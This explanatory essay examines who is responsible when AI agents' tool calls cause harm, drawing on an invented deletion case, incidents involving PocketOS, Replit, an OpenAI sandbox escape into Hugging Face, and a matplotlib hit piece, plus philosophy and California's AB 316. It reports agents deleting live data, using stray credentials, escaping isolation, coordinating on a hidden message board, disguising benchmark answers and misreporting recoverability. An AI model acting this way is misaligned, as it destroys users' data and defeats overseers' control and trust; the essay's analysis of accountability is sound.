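# Who is responsible when an AI system proposes an action and software carries it out

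## What happens between an AI's text and an action, and who takes part?

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to choose actions and other software to carry them out. Businesses and individuals use agents to write code, answer customers, fill in web forms and manage cloud servers. The language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or move money. Ordinary software reads the model's output, picks out the parts formatted as commands and runs them, often before anyone has looked at them.

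Several companies are usually involved in turning an AI's text into an action. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that almost all of them relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A company that sells an agent has therefore often bought the model from another company, and its customers then connect the agent to services run by still others.

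When an agent destroys something, such as a customer's files, each of these parties can blame another, and all of their accounts can be true. The company that trained the model can say that it produced only text, which someone else's software ran. The makers of that software can reply that the customer turned on the access. The customer may have granted that access for a different purpose, and the employee using the agent may have asked for something harmless.

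An invented case makes this easier to follow. A firm runs appointment software for veterinary clinics and keeps the clinics' records on a rented cloud volume, which is a virtual disk. An employee tells a coding agent to clear out the old test storage, because the firm is still paying for it. The agent lists the volumes. One has the name `bookings-old`, left over from a move two years earlier, and it holds the live records. The model's next output contains this:

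```
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_0417",
  "name": "delete_volume",
  "input": { "volume": "bookings-old", "force": true }
}
```

Nothing has happened to the volume yet.

### From input to execution

Before the model produced that output, the agent framework assembled all of the model's input. The framework is the software that prompts the model, reads its output and turns parts of it into executed commands. The input contained standing instructions, the employee's request, the results of earlier commands and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the form its arguments must take. OpenAI's *Function calling* advises developers to describe a tool well enough that an intern could use it with no other help. So a person wrote the description of `delete_volume`, and may or may not have mentioned that deletion is permanent.

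The output above is a tool call, which is structured text that names a command and its arguments for other software to run. It follows the format in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, where an identifier matches the result to the call. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". OpenAI describes the same arrangement for its own models, with the developer's application executing the code and sending the output back.

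The framework now reads the call, finds the function with that name and checks the call against its permission rules. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule can deny an action, allow it, or require a person's approval first. The software checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule. Anthropic stresses that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules. Instructions to the model only affect what it attempts. If the employee had typed "never delete anything without asking me", the instruction would probably have made a deletion call less likely, but it would not have blocked one. The rules also have gaps. They match the text of a command, so a rule against one way of writing a deletion can miss the same deletion written differently.

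An ask rule produces a permission prompt, a request that a person approve the action before it runs. Often, though, no person sees one. Current versions of Claude Code start most interactive sessions in what Anthropic calls auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that go beyond the request, touch unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to result from hostile text. Anthropic cautions that the mode does not guarantee safety. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate layers of control in Codex, the company's coding agent. A sandbox limits what a command can reach, and an approval policy determines when the software must stop and request approval. Codex sends those requests to the user by default, but a setting can route them to a reviewing model instead. Staufer and colleagues counted six business agents that could run on triggers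 such as an incoming email, with no person involved in the execution.

If the call passes, the framework sends it to the cloud host with a secret token that the host issued to the firm. The token proves that the firm's account may give the command, but it doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the command. Few agents supply that information by other means. Of the 30 in the index, only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests so that the receiving site could verify their origin.

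The token's permissions matter more here than who is using it. Twenty of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. The standard lets a service list only the tools that a token's permissions cover. If the token had permitted only reading, the service could have left `delete_volume` out of the model's options.

The protocol requires the service to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. The invented call passes all three checks because the volume exists, the token is valid and there is only one request. The host deletes the volume and returns a short confirmation. The framework adds the confirmation to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model's output contains no further call.

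A returned result can also bring an outsider into the cycle, since the text that leads to a tool call may come from someone none of the other parties has ever dealt with. In 2025, security researchers found that Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, could treat text on a malicious web page as a command.

### Who decided what

The company that trained the model is the model developer, and the makers of the framework are the framework authors. The cloud host is the tool provider because it operates the outside service on which the command takes effect. The veterinary software firm is the deployer because it used the agent for its own purposes and gave the agent access and permissions. The firm's employee, who set the task, is the user. The clinics have a contract with the firm. A dog owner who arrives for an operation that is no longer on the calendar is a third party, because the owner has a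 contract with the clinic but not with anyone who built or ran the agent.

None of these people decided to delete the clinics' records. What they did decide was smaller.

| What made the deletion possible | Who decided it | What could have been different |
|---|---|---|
| Training left the model apt to act on a name without checking for recent use | Model developer | More training on checks before destructive steps |
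| Default permissions let cloud commands run without a prompt | Framework authors | A default that asks first |
| The credential covered the whole account, deletion included | Deployer, within the options the tool provider offered | A credential for test storage only |
| No confirmation rule applied to deletions | Deployer, framework authors and tool provider | A rule that a person must confirm each deletion |
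| The task wording mentioned "old test storage" and named no volumes | User | A list of the volumes to delete |

The records might well have survived if any one of these decisions had been different, so the question of whose choice made the difference has five answers. But some decisions had more power to prevent the deletion than others. A credential that worked only on test storage would have stopped it whatever the model wrote, while better training or a more exact request would only have improved the odds. A confirmation rule would have put the command in front of a person, who might have approved it anyway. Recorded incidents, unlike this invented one, can show which of these safeguards tends to be missing.

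Any of three parties could have supplied the confirmation rule. The firm could have written a rule to ask before deletions, the framework's developers could have shipped one, and the host could have labeled its tool so that the framework would ask. According to OpenAI, Codex always requires approval for a call to an outside tool labeled "destructive", and whoever publishes the tool supplies that label. A host that leaves it off may remove the only prompt that would have reached a person. The Model Context Protocol does not rule this out, because it recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call but does not require any particular way of asking. It also tells frameworks not to trust a tool's labels unless they trust the server behind them.

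One company or person often fills several of these roles. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent, writes the framework and hosts the virtual computer the agent works on. When a developer switches on Anthropic's web search or code execution tools, Anthropic runs them on its own servers, so it is both model developer and tool provider. A hobbyist who runs an agent on a home computer is both deployer and user. Seven of the 30 agents in the index have open-source frameworks, and a deployer who rewrites one of these frameworks also becomes a framework author.

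HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, is at the other extreme. It runs on OpenAI's models, HubSpot supplies the platform, and the customer configures the agent by filling in templates. Staufer and colleagues call the result a "joint product" of platform and customer, neither of whom fully controls or can see what the other contributed. An injured person can bring most complaints about ChatGPT Agent's design to one company, but with Breeze they must first work out whose part failed.

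### What "responsible" can mean

Even when every decision is known, "who is responsible?" can mean several things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished them in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) with a story about a sea captain. The captain was responsible for the ship's safety because that was his job. He drank throughout the voyage and was responsible for the wreck, though he always said the winter storms were responsible. The doctors thought him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. The courts held him legally responsible for the losses, and he was morally responsible for the deaths.

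Boxer's *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'* lists Hart's four varieties of responsibility: role, causal, liability and capacity. Liability responsibility can be legal or moral, and the two need separate handling because a person can have either without the other.

Anything that helps cause an outcome has causal responsibility for it, including a storm, a model's output, a misleading volume name or a missing prompt. In the invented case, "the model caused the deletion" is true but blames nobody. Role responsibility comes with a position. For example, the firm's operations manager is responsible for the backups because that is her job, whether or not she knew that a colleague was using an agent. Capacity responsibility is the ability to understand what one ought to do and to act on it, and it bears on whether an AI system could itself deserve blame. In what follows, the moral question is about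 blameworthiness, which means deserving criticism for an outcome, and the legal question is about liability, which is a duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty.

Accountability is different again. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies, uses a definition from Bovens's earlier work on public bodies, in which an actor owes some forum an explanation of its conduct, the forum may question and judge, and consequences may follow. A party can owe that explanation without having done anything wrong, but it needs records to give one. The review matches parties to records, such as evaluation reports for the model developer, application logs for those who build on the model, and audit trails for the deployer. The scheme fits agents imperfectly because it has no separate place for the tool provider and puts end users and affected people in a single row, which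 would group the employee who set the task with the dog owner.

The records themselves can be sparse. Codex can log whether a person or a setting approved each tool call, which someone investigating the lost bookings would want to know, but OpenAI leaves the export of those logs off by default. For 12 of the 30 agents in the index, Staufer and colleagues found either no usage monitoring or only a notice when users reach their usage limit.

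### Control, knowledge and liability without blame

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blameworthiness: the person had control over what happened, and they either knew of the risk or were at fault for not knowing. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds a version of these conditions at the core of Hart's book and traces it back at least to Aristotle. In this version, the person must be able to understand the considerations that bear on an action and to direct their own behaviour. Control used to seem the more difficult condition. In the last twenty years or so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, the knowledge condition has proved troublesome too, enough to raise doubts about whether people are ever responsible at all.

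The engineer at the veterinary software firm who created the account-wide credential had control, because the host's settings page offered a narrower one. How much she needed to know to be blameworthy is disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* discusses whether blame requires awareness that one's conduct is wrong all things considered, only a belief in the features that make it wrong (here, that the credential could delete live data), or merely the capacity for such awareness.

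Suppose she never thought about deletion. She has an excuse if blame requires an actual belief that it could happen, but she may well be blameworthy if being able to find out is enough, because a minute on the settings page would have told her. Even if blame requires actual belief, her ignorance would be culpable if she had skipped the host's security instructions knowing that they might matter, and she would be to blame for skipping them.

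Agents make both conditions harder to meet because they split control and knowledge between different parties. The model developer may know from its own tests how often the model takes destructive shortcuts, but it does not control the firm's credential. The firm controls the credential but has to guess how the model tends to behave. HubSpot and its customers are in much the same position, because the platform cannot anticipate every use and the customer cannot inspect the model.

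Liability does not always require either condition. In most common-law countries, someone who keeps a leopard must pay for the injuries it causes, however careful they have been. If a keeper buys a good lock and has it inspected every month, but it fails because of a flaw no inspection would have found and the leopard mauls a neighbour, the keeper still has to pay. Lawyers call this strict liability, and the usual justification is that the keeper, not the neighbour, chose to bring the danger into the neighbourhood.

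A person can also be to blame without being liable. Most common-law systems recognise no general duty to rescue, so a stranger who watches a child drown in shallow water when they could have waded in is not liable to the family.

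## What do recorded incidents show about who could have prevented the harm?

The invented deletion of the clinics' records closely resembles a real incident. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS in nine seconds. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle assignments. The agent was Cursor, a code editor that can run commands by itself, using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on a volume at the cloud host Railway.

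### PocketOS

Jer Crane, the company's founder, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent had been doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing, when a credential failed to match. The agent searched for another, found a token in an unrelated file, and used it to send Railway a single request to delete a volume that held live data. Railway's software deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

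He blames both Cursor and Railway, but Railway somewhat more. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says nothing warned him that it could also delete production data. Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive commands. Its built-in instructions and PocketOS's project rules both told the model to avoid such commands, but Cursor did not enforce those instructions or rules against this request.

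Railway replied on 28 April with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Abdelwahab, a member of its staff. He concedes Crane's main complaint. A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same command sent by a program through the API, the interface for software, deleted the volume immediately with no undo. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API that week.

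Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power over an account, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, limited to one workspace or one project, and says PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. He also admits that Railway's setup process steered people towards "a token with more access than the work required". A narrower token might not have saved the database. Abdelwahab says project tokens are limited in where they work, but he mentions no limit on which commands they allow. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token for that service might still have been able to delete its volume. The delay would have made the deletion reversible whichever token the agent found.

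Railway had reason to know that its API deleted volumes without a delay. A customer, antjanlaban (2026), asked for help on Railway's support forum in *Postgress volume lost* after deleting the wrong volume through the same API on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS's loss. An employee replied that the API "bypasses this safeguard" and quoted Railway's documentation, which described the deletion as permanent. The reply has no exact date and may have come after 24 April. But the customer's post describes an ordinary human mistake, so the missing delay was a hazard even without AI agents.

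The data was recoverable. Railway keeps separate off-site disaster backups, and according to Abdelwahab the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, recovered the data within 30 minutes of finding out. But according to Crane's original post, he raised the alarm on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and Cooper replied to him there. Those statements are hard to reconcile. If Cooper understood the problem on Friday, Railway could have ended the outage that evening. In any case, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told its customer whether recovery was possible. A support team that knew about the off-site copies could have spared the rental firms much of the weekend's disruption.

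Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from either Cursor or Anthropic after the recovery.

PocketOS could also have stored its powerful token somewhere the agent couldn't read it, and kept a recent backup with another company. Railway disclosed in its documentation, which Crane quotes, that wiping a volume deletes its backups. By Crane's account, nobody decided to give the agent access to production; someone left the token in a file it could read. The Freedom of the Press Foundation is therefore a little unfair in blaming the loss partly on such a decision. Crane does not say in his post whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask a person before running commands, so it is unclear whether a permission prompt was missing because of Cursor's design or a customer's setting.

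The request and its effect are well established, but the agent's reason for sending the request is not, because the only direct evidence is text the agent produced afterwards. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Newspapers called this a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and tend to produce what pleases the user. An angry customer who asks which rules an agent broke will probably get a list of broken rules. Abdelwahab repeats the explanation that the agent saw deletion as a step towards fixing something else, but offers no separate evidence.

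### Hugging Face

Four companies shared the work in the PocketOS incident. In the intrusion into Hugging Face three months later, OpenAI filled nearly every role. It had trained the models, built the software that ran them, set their tasks and granted their access.

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of characters as proof. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which carried out most of what followed, was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work and relied on isolation instead. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet access, but it could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted on its own network.

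The agents got out through Artifactory. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they ran code on 41 of the platform's dataset-processing workers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at its offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board improvised inside Artifactory, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. They exchanged more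 than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

According to the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked. The usual explanation, which OpenAI (2026) gave in its first disclosure on 21 July, is that the models were hunting for the test's solutions. But the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of finding each other, and they spent most of their later effort making those answers look honestly earned. They expected the scorer to check their methods, although OpenAI had apparently never built such a check. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the reason for the attack.

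Impossible tasks seem to have started much of it. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have not been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The benchmark's creators had warned that some tasks might have no solution. Leaving out the doubtful tasks would have been easy, but a test of maximum ability needs tasks that no earlier model could do, and nobody could be sure which were impossible and which were merely hard.

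OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene, all documented in its own report. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes in Artifactory, and around 26 May an internal team saw both the message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network, but the on-call responders advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it with some routes closed, and reported a flaw to JFrog. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents were on the public internet again through a different flaw.

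Stopping the June run would probably not have been enough, because the July runs were new. The restart looks like the more serious mistake. By then OpenAI had direct evidence that its agents could take over the one service connecting them to everything else, yet it put agents back behind a patched version of that service. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand the importance of the message board. But OpenAI's own responders had identified it on 27 June, so the company had the information and did not get it to the people who needed it.

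OpenAI also had tools that might have helped. It estimates that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround its commercial coding agent cut attacks on outside infrastructure to less than one per cent of the earlier rate. OpenAI ran those experiments on an incident it had already studied, so they probably overstate how well the tools work. It had a reason to leave out the commercial instructions, which would have changed the behaviour it was testing. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm, which OpenAI already used on its internal coding agents.

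Other parties had less power to prevent the intrusion. JFrog could not fix flaws nobody had found. Some Hugging Face users had left their account keys public, and the agents used them. Hugging Face could have searched its public datasets for such keys and kept production credentials further from the machines that process uploads, but it could not have known that another company's test was about to reach it. Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, wrote to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

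### Two shorter cases

Replit sells an online service in which an agent writes a customer's software and Replit hosts the result, so it is both framework author and tool provider. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was trying it out when the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that he had declared a freeze on all changes, which evidently did not block the commands. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of test databases from live ones, better ways to restore data, and a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. Replit could make all these changes without asking another company. Lemkin could easily have kept real data out of the trial.

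The Replit agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. According to the technology writer Vanlightly, Lemkin tried anyway and it worked. An agent's account of what it has done and what is still possible can be wrong, which is another reason for caution about the explanation Crane received.

In February 2026 an agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it, and the agent published a blog post attacking him by name. He described the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. At first nobody could tell who owned the agent, and the owner later contacted Shambaugh without giving a name. The owner could have read the post in a few minutes before it was published. A rule requiring agents to have traceable owners would not have stopped the post, but it would have given Shambaugh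 someone to ask for a retraction.

### How far to trust the parties' own accounts

Nearly all these facts come from companies describing their own failures or their suppliers'. They are most reliable where people with opposed interests agree. Crane had already contacted lawyers when he wrote his post, and Railway had a reputation to protect, yet both say that one API request deleted the volume immediately and without confirmation. Admissions are also fairly trustworthy. Only OpenAI has described the advice of 27 June, and it is hard to see why the company would invent something so damaging. But its report does not give the reasons for that advice, so an outsider cannot judge whether the responders were careless or badly informed.

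Omissions are the bigger problem. In its 21 July disclosure, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally but did not say when. The August report shows that the decisive alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. The July disclosure was accurate, but it made detection seem faster than the later timeline supports. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that even the August report omits the prompt OpenAI gave the agents. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether clearer limits in the task might have helped.

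Statements about causes and remedies deserve the most doubt. OpenAI attributes the intrusion to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", although its own analysis found that the prototype had increasingly probed off-limits systems during training. In its post, Railway recommends several of its own products for agents and assures readers that an agent using one of them cannot "go rogue".

Inviting outside investigators helps, but it has limits. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate or at least review the most serious ones. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine, excluded its own response to the warnings from the scope, and could redact non-public information. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They write that concern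 about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. They are a good source on what the agents did, but they can't settle whether OpenAI's managers acted reasonably. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face published a more technical account than OpenAI, with code and evidence from its own systems, and later corrected its description of how long the attack had lasted. Candour was probably easier for Hugging Face because it was the injured party.

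### What each party could have done

Whoever controlled a credential, a deletion rule or a network connection could usually have prevented the harm most cheaply. As in the invented case, better training would only have made the harm less likely. No party has published the cost of prevention, so the costs below are estimates based on the kind of work involved and, where possible, on how quickly a company made the change afterwards. They are probably too low, because they cover fixing a weakness that an accident had already exposed, and finding it beforehand might have meant checking hundreds of others.

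| Case and party | What it could have done | Likely cost | What it knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PocketOS:** Anthropic, model developer | Train the model more heavily to ask before deleting | High, with no guarantee | Not public |
| Cursor, framework author | Hold commands that delete cloud data until a person approves | Moderate, with more interruptions for users | According to Crane, a team member had acknowledged a serious bug in enforcing limits on the agent in December 2025 |
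| Railway, tool provider | Delay API deletions by 48 hours; show clearly what each token can do | Low for the delay, which it added within days | The dashboard had a delay and the API did not |
| PocketOS, deployer and user | Keep the token away from the agent; keep a recent backup elsewhere | Low | Crane says he did not know the token's reach; Railway's documentation disclosed the weakness of the backups |
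| **Hugging Face:** OpenAI, in nearly every role | Keep tests stopped after 5 July until it had rebuilt the isolation; monitor agents during tests | Moderate, mainly delayed research | Message board and forbidden internet access in May; alerts on 27 June and 5 July |
| JFrog, maker of Artifactory | Find and fix the flaws first | High | OpenAI reported one flaw on 6 July, but the agents then used another |
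| Hugging Face, injured party | Search public datasets for exposed keys; isolate the machines that process uploads | Moderate | Nothing about OpenAI's tests |
| Hugging Face users with exposed keys | Keep the keys private or cancel them | Low | Not public |
| **Replit:** Replit, framework author and tool provider | Separate test data from live data | Moderate | Not public |
| Lemkin, user | Try the agent on dummy data | Low | He was still testing the product |
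| **Matplotlib:** the agent's owner, deployer | Read posts before publication | Low | Not public |

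## Can the AI system itself be blamed?

The AI system itself is a candidate for blame, along with the people and companies that could have prevented these incidents. PocketOS's agent produced text that read like an employee's confession. The companies behind an agent benefit if people take such text at face value, because they lose nothing when the software is blamed.

### The case for holding machines responsible

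Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that a moral agent does not need a mind. They count something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it responds. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They call such an agent "accountable", meaning only that it is the source of the action, and they reserve responsibility, praise and blame for beings that have intentions. A search-and-rescue dog, one of their examples, is accountable in this sense for finding a missing person, even if it thinks it is playing a game.

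For machines that do harm, they suggest remedies that also don't require the machine to have a mind, such as modifying it, disconnecting it or deleting it without a backup. On this view, PocketOS's agent was the source of a bad act, and engineers would have reason to change it even if every person involved had behaved well. This view is useful, but it doesn't support blaming the agent, because the responsibility it describes is closer to Hart's causal responsibility, which a storm can have.

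Christian List goes further in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Corporations are non-human agents that people already hold responsible. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sailed from Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry blamed the company as well as members of the crew. List thinks an organisation is fit to be held responsible if it faces morally significant choices, can make judgements about them on the evidence, and controls what it does. He tentatively argues that an AI system that met those conditions would be fit to be held responsible too. He also suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if some arrangement transfers the liability.

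A company, unlike a coding agent, has people who can respond to criticism. Its directors read the inquiry's report, feel ashamed or fear for their jobs, and make sure that somebody checks the doors. A fine also takes money the company wanted to keep, whereas a coding agent owns nothing. It is also hard to identify what exactly to blame, because PocketOS's agent was a temporary combination of a model, a framework, a customer's rules and a stray token, and many other customers were presumably using the same model at that moment.

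### What blame asks of the person blamed

The usual starting point for the opposing view is P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), which describes "reactive attitudes" such as resentment, gratitude and indignation. These are responses to the good or ill will that people show one another. If someone treads on your hand, it hurts just as much whether they did it by accident or out of contempt, but you resent only the contempt. People tend to suspend these attitudes towards a small child or someone who is delusional, and think instead about how to manage or treat them. Gary Watson, in *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987), took this to mean that blame is a form of communication. To blame someone is to make a demand of them, so they must be able to understand it.

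Robert Sparrow makes a similar point about punishment in *Killer Robots* (2007), as part of a larger argument that nobody may be responsible for what autonomous weapons do. An army could dismantle a robot that had killed prisoners, but that would satisfy no one, because the robot would not suffer in the way punishment requires. If a machine could suffer in that way, Sparrow adds, its destruction in battle would be as troubling as a soldier's death, which would remove much of the reason for sending machines to war.

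List could accept that today's agents fail his conditions, and a follower of Strawson could accept that some future machine might be a proper target of resentment. They disagree about whether it is enough for a system to reason and act in the right way, or whether it must also care about what it has done and what others think of it.

### The PocketOS apology

The apology looks like evidence that the agent could meet at least some of these demands. The agent identified the rules that applied and admitted that it had guessed when it should have checked. This has some weight by List's standards, because the agent could apply a rule to a case and reach the right verdict, at least afterwards and when asked.

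But someone who apologises also promises to behave differently. Crane's conversation did not change the model's weights, and a new session would begin with no record of the episode unless someone supplied one. Crane could have pasted the apology into the project's rules, which might have made a repeat less likely. That would have been managing the agent, which Strawson thought people do when they have stopped blaming.

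Besides a model's tendency to please, there is another reason to doubt that the apology explains why the agent sent the request. When Crane asked, the model's input contained the rules, the command and his question. Someone who had never touched the database could have written much the same confession from that material.

Experiments give more reason for doubt. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, but their written reasoning gave other grounds for the choice and almost never mentioned the pattern. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, compares a model's explanation with its internal workings. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway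 estimated the sum while another found its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school.

Those models are old now, and self-reports from newer ones may be more accurate. People also misdescribe their own reasons. Rerunning the session is a better way to learn why an agent deleted a volume than asking the agent. An investigator with the full log can rerun it many times, change one thing, such as how clearly the volume is marked as live, and count how often the deletion recurs.

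### Electronic persons

A court can hold something liable without finding it blameworthy. Companies are legal persons, and a legislature could give AI systems the same status. In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider this for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The other options included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, and the resolution placed responsibility with humans for the time being.

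Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant replied that year in *Of, for, and by the people*. They accepted that a legislature could create such persons, because legal personality is a bundle of rights and duties that the law can grant to almost anything. But they objected that it would shield the humans behind the system. A manufacturer could keep the profits while the robot carried the legal risk, and an injured person would be left to sue a robot with no money.

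Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, a body that governments had set up to support the price of tin. It collapsed in 1985 with debts of hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989 the House of Lords ruled that its creditors could not recover the money from the member governments, because the council was a separate legal person.

A defender of electronic personality could answer that limited companies already work this way, and that compulsory insurance would ensure the robot could pay. But the compensation would then come from the insurance, and a legislature could require the deployer to buy the same policy, so nobody would need to sue a robot. The European Parliament moved away from the idea in 2020, when it recommended that any new liability rules begin by making clear that AI systems have no legal personality.

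### California's AB 316

Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's harm. The section comes from AB 316, a bill written by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell. Her office announced the governor's signature in October 2025, and according to the law firm Baker Botts, the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

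Hardly anyone had tried arguing that the AI system itself was to blame. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the final analysis for members of the Assembly, describes the bill as "largely preemptive" and notes that defendants in AI cases had relied on other arguments, such as free speech. The closest precedent came from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to honour it, and a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars.

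The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) quotes a news report in which the airline called the chatbot a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) quotes the ruling, in which the tribunal wrote more carefully that the airline's argument amounted to this "in effect" and called it "a remarkable submission". The best-known example of a company blaming its AI is therefore partly the tribunal's summary of a weaker argument.

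The legal idea behind the barred defence is older than AI. A careless defendant can sometimes escape liability by showing that an independent force broke the chain of causation between the carelessness and the injury. AB 316 prevents defendants from arguing that the AI was that force.

It does not make anyone liable by itself. A plaintiff who alleges negligence must still show that the defendant owed a duty of care and broke it, and that the breach caused the harm. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill risked imposing strict liability. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Legislators responded in September 2025 by adding a list of what defendants may still argue. If the clinics in the invented case sued the veterinary software firm in California, the law would sort the firm's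 possible arguments roughly like this:

| The firm's argument | Does AB 316 allow it? |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted the records by itself, so the firm did not cause the loss | No |
| No reasonable firm would have expected an agent to mistake live records for test data | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| A disk failure had already destroyed the records | Yes, as evidence about causation |
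| The cloud host should have delayed the deletion | Yes, as evidence of another party's fault |
| The clinics had agreed to a cap on damages | Yes, as another affirmative defence, if the cap is valid |

The firm could also deny that it had been careless. But it probably cannot ask a jury to assign part of the fault to the agent, because the law refers to the fault of another "person or entity" and an AI system is not a legal person.

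The first two arguments in the table are hard to tell apart. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the bill seeks to rule out the claim that an AI "acted unforeseeably", yet the enacted text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two. The most natural reading is that a defendant may present evidence about what people could have known, but may not use the machine's independence as an excuse. On that reading the change is modest, but it keeps a trial focused on what the firm knew about agents and what it did with that knowledge.

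### The dispute over "rogue"

Outside court, companies and journalists still often describe an agent as having "gone rogue". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, criticized this language at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, Ferguson argued that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?"

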